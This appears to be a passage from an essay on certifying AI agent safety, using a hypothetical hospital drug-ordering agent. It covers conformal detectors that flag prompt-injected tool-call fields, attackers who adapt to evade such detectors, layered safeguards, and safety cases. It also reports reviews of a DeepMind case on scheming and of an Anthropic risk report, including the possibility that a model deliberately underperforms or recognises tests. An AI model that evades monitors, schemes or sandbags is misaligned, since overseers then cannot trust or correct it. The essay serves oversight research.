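A more careful use of conformal methods changes how often the agent acts alone. A detector scores each proposed action, and the developer sets a cut-off above which the action goes to a person. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the separate fields of a tool call, such as the recipient of an email. Its detector compares each field with untrusted text and with the user's request to estimate whether a hidden instruction has changed the field.

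Suppose the hospital wants no more than 1% of doses to be ones that a malicious letter has changed and the software has nevertheless allowed. It would proceed as follows:

1. Collect 999 past orders and have pharmacists mark the doses that a letter improperly changed.
2. Give every dose a score, with a higher score for more suspicious ones.
3. For each possible cut-off, count the changed doses that score no higher than it and would get through.
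4. Add one to the count, divide by 1,000, and choose the highest cut-off that keeps the result at or below 1%.

The chosen cut-off can let through up to nine changed doses, since (9 + 1)/1,000 = 1%. The added one is the next order, which the calculation counts as a failure in order to be cautious. If the next order is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that it could equally well have been any of them, the chance that it is both changed and allowed is at most 1%. This guarantee doesn't require a normal distribution or a good detector, but a poor detector lowers the cut-off and sends more good orders to the pharmacist.

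With n past orders, the smallest limit anyone can certify is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 orders. That is fewer than the 30,000 runs in the earlier calculation because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over the samples the hospital might have drawn, so an unlucky sample could produce a cut-off that is too high. Rahman and colleagues also give a version with a stated confidence level, which needs about as many cases as the 3/p rule.

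Their main argument is that averages can hide dangerous errors. If a drug order has ten fields and the error limit is 1% across all of them, the dose could be wrong in 10% of orders as long as everything else was right. In one of their tests, a limit on whole tool calls kept violations to 2.9% of fields overall but let through every attacked field that decided where an action went. They therefore set a separate limit for each type of field, but there isn't enough data for rare types. A 1% limit at 95% confidence would take about 300 examples, and they had only about 91 password-like fields across all six models tested. They pooled these with other risky fields, so the resulting certificate covers only the pooled group. A hospital would have the same problem with a dangerous drug that it seldom prescribes.

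The method also interferes with legitimate work. In replays of recorded runs, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.7% to zero. But the share of tasks completed fell from 35.1% to 25.2% when the software replaced suspicious values with trusted ones, and to 9.9% when it rejected the call. The software interfered with 31% of harmless fields. If the rate were the same for doses at the hospital, pharmacists would have to review about 31,000 good orders a year. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and a better detector would reduce the number of good orders to review.

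Even with a perfect detector, an agent must refuse some cases if its error rate is above the allowed limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that if the agent is wrong in a share μ of all cases, and may be wrong in at most a share a of those it handles itself, it must refuse at least (μ − a)/(1 − a) of all cases. An agent that gets 5% of orders wrong, with a limit of 1%, must refuse at least 4%, or 4,000 of the hospital's orders a year.

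### When the data drift or attackers adapt

The guarantee no longer applies once new cases stop resembling the old ones. Rahman and colleagues show that the failure rate is then at most the original limit plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any one event. If a new template for notes shifts the distribution by 0.05, a 1% limit becomes 6%. The hospital rarely knows this distance, so the formula is mainly a reason to recalibrate.

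The actual damage can be much smaller. In one test the detector gradually got worse, but a fixed cut-off stayed within its 2% limit until the distance reached about 0.41. Recalibrating on freshly labelled cases kept the failure rate between 0.1% and 0.5% throughout.

Attackers are harder to deal with because they can study the detector and choose their inputs accordingly. In another test, where the attacker's value no longer appeared word for word in the text, the detector did worse than random guessing. A cut-off set on the older attacks let through 4.8% of the targeted fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibration brought this down to 0.06% or less, but only by interfering with 84% of harmless fields. Recalibration also requires labelled examples of the new attack, which the hospital would probably get only after somebody had used it.

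The method stopped every attack, including types of attack that were new to it, when attackers picked the least detectable of several successful prompts. This is encouraging, but Rahman and colleagues call such results empirical, not certified. They also excluded attackers who use a computer to optimise a prompt's wording against the model.

### Combining the layers

A system with several safeguards needs a figure for the whole. Take the three-layer design of Bensalem and colleagues, and suppose that each layer does its job with probability 99.9%. The probability that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of the three failure probabilities, 0.3%. All three therefore hold with probability at least:

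0.999 + 0.999 + 0.999 − 2 = 0.997

This is true whether or not the failures are related. If they were independent, the answer would be 0.999³, or 99.7003%, so dropping the assumption barely changes the result. Bensalem and colleagues offer a second lower bound that adds back the probability of each pair of layers failing together, but it can be too high. If the three layers always fail at the same moments, it gives 100%, although the system works only 99.9% of the time.

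Independence matters much more when layers back each other up, so that harm occurs only if all three fail. If failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion times. Without independence, the guarantee is still only 1 in 1,000. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers can't feasibly confirm that failures are independent and have no strong reason to believe it, because some situations are hard for every component. A developer therefore shouldn't multiply failure rates, though adding them is safe.

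The confidence levels must also be combined. If each layer's 99.9% figure comes from a separate test at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one figure is wrong could be as high as 15%. To have 95% confidence in the total, the hospital needs about 98.3% confidence in each layer's figure, which takes about 4,100 trials per layer without a failure, instead of 3,000.

Trials within a run may also be dependent. For example, one misread weight can make every later order wrong, so 30,000 orders from 1,000 runs may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent trials. The simplest remedy is to count each run as one trial, which fails if any order in it is wrong. Other statistical methods exist for dependent data, but Bensalem and colleagues report that nobody has yet extended them to agent runs of varying length checked by several different layers.

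### A safety case for the hospital agent

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted it, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In a safety case, as Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) describe it in *LLMs as Judges*, the developer states a claim about the system, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each of these with evidence, such as a test result or a proof, and an argument for why that evidence is enough. The developer reviews the case first, and the authority then accepts it unless it finds major flaws in the reasoning or the evidence.

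The hospital's main claim could be that fewer than 2 in 10,000 of the agent's orders on named wards give a patient a dangerous drug or dose. Its case might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order above the recorded limit, or against a recorded allergy, reaches the pharmacy | Every order passes through the action checker, and the checker is correct | Machine-checked proof, plus tests of the network connections | The agent finds another route to the pharmacy's server |
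| The model chooses the wrong patient or drug in fewer than 1 in 10,000 orders | Future orders resemble the test cases | 30,000 test cases without such an error | The model recognises tests, or its supplier replaces it |
| Wrong weights or allergy lists affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 orders | Staff find and correct errors quickly | Continuous monitoring, with 30,000 rechecked orders and no dangerous error so far | An error too small to trigger an alarm |

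If the proof's assumptions hold, it adds nothing to the failure rate, and the rates allowed by the other two claims add up to 2 in 10,000. With 95% confidence in each of those claims, the hospital has at least 90% confidence in the total. That rate still allows up to 20 dangerous orders a year, so the hospital would also have to argue that this is acceptable, perhaps because its doctors make more such orders.

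A good reviewer would notice that none of the three claims covers the agent failing to order a needed antibiotic. Each claim can be true and well supported while the safety case omits a way the agent could harm a patient.

### Relying on the system around the AI

The strongest evidence in this example concerns ordinary code, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They would trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with guards that engineers can build and verify by conventional methods. The alternative is trying to make the AI itself trustworthy through training and internal safeguards, and they think both approaches deserve research.

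They take nuclear power as a model. One system runs the plant, a second steps in when conditions approach a limit, and a third shuts the reactor down. Only the shutdown system has to meet the most demanding target. The second system reduces how often the plant has to shut down, which is disruptive and expensive. At the hospital, another language model could review orders before they reach the action checker. Nobody would need to certify this reviewer, since its job would be to catch errors early so that fewer orders are blocked and fewer treatments delayed.

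The weakness of this approach is that a guard needs accurate information about its surroundings. An ordinary navigation system can tell whether a drone has left its permitted airspace, but a self-driving car needs AI to recognise a pedestrian. Before an Uber test car killed a woman walking with a bicycle in Arizona in 2018, its software spent more than four seconds switching between labels such as "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" without correctly predicting her path. The hospital has both kinds of information. An electronic scale gives a patient's weight directly, but a language model has to find an allergy mentioned only in a referral letter, and if it misses the allergy, even a perfectly verified allergy rule will not protect the patient.

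Bloomfield and Rushby also explain how careful engineering and testing can support each other. A record of n hours without a failure gives only even odds of another n hours without one. If engineers already have 95% confidence that the system contains no faults, the same record justifies expecting about another 10n hours without a failure. Manufacturers can extend the claim year by year as experience accumulates, without testing for a billion hours, though the earliest users bear more of the risk. The method depends on a sound reason for the initial confidence. A proof could provide one for the dose program, but the hospital has nothing comparable for the language model.

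### What reviewers found in AI companies' cases

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. To cause such harm, the model would need both awareness of its situation and the stealth of a highly skilled person, and tests suggested that it lacked at least one.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument but found important gaps. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or explained whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. It also had not explained whether the case covered the model's tools and memory as well as the model.

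The reviewers also challenged the idea that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both were accidents that required no concealment, though someone who meant to cause such damage might have had to hide the intention. The accidents still contradict DeepMind's premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm.

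Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. DeepMind also had no proof that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for approving a deployment, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to approve one or only as research. Bloomfield helped develop the review method, so the team was not a neutral judge of how well the method works, but others can check most of the gaps it found in the published document.

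Anthropic's risk reports have a similar purpose, and the company gave its reviewers more access. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, it obtained non-public evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from the model automating research and development. METR concluded in its May 2026 review that the report did not adequately support this claim. An outside reviewer with privileged access can therefore still reject a company's argument, although the rejection doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

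### Bias and the capacity to review

A developer who writes its own safety case usually wants to release the product, so it may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. An earlier paper by Barrett and colleagues, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), offers a checklist on which safety case writers record whether they have looked for evidence against their own claim. This helps only if they answer honestly. The reviewers of DeepMind's case went further and tried to show that the system was unsafe. They assessed some risks individually before discussing them, so that neither the company nor their colleagues would influence them too early, and they wrote three "counter-cases" arguing against approval. A regulator could require an independent team to write a counter-case.

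Regulators may not have enough experts to review safety cases. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control safety case that ran to more than 500 pages, with nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers generally know less about the system than its developers, and when a case is hard to follow, they may check its presentation more than its argument. The DeepMind review took six people one day a week for three months to complete a single round of comments. AI companies sometimes release a new model within three months of the last one, so a review at that pace could finish after the model was out of date.

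Language models can help review safety cases. When Yu and colleagues tested four models on this task, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 did best, but the models sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to be useful. Newer models may do better. Still, if the reviewer and the agent are built on the same model, they could share blind spots. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors examine companies' safety cases along with the raw test results, which would add expertise without every regulator having to hire its own experts. Aviation has gone further in sharing the work, with the FAA letting designated engineers inside manufacturers carry out some of its checks. Bloomfield and Rushby think this has mostly worked well, but the Boeing 737 MCAS scandal showed that such engineers can come under their employer's influence.

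The kind of evidence also affects the regulator's workload. An official can run a proof checker on the hospital's first claim in minutes. Levy and Perl argue that a regulator without AI specialists could use their sampling test, because it is automatic and doesn't require access to the model's weights. The other claims still need human judgement, but an official doesn't have to repair a weak case. Barrett and colleagues spent much of their time supplying analysis that DeepMind hadn't published, and note that with closer contact with DeepMind they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. If the hospital's case doesn't name the model version or the wards it covers, the regulator can send it back immediately.
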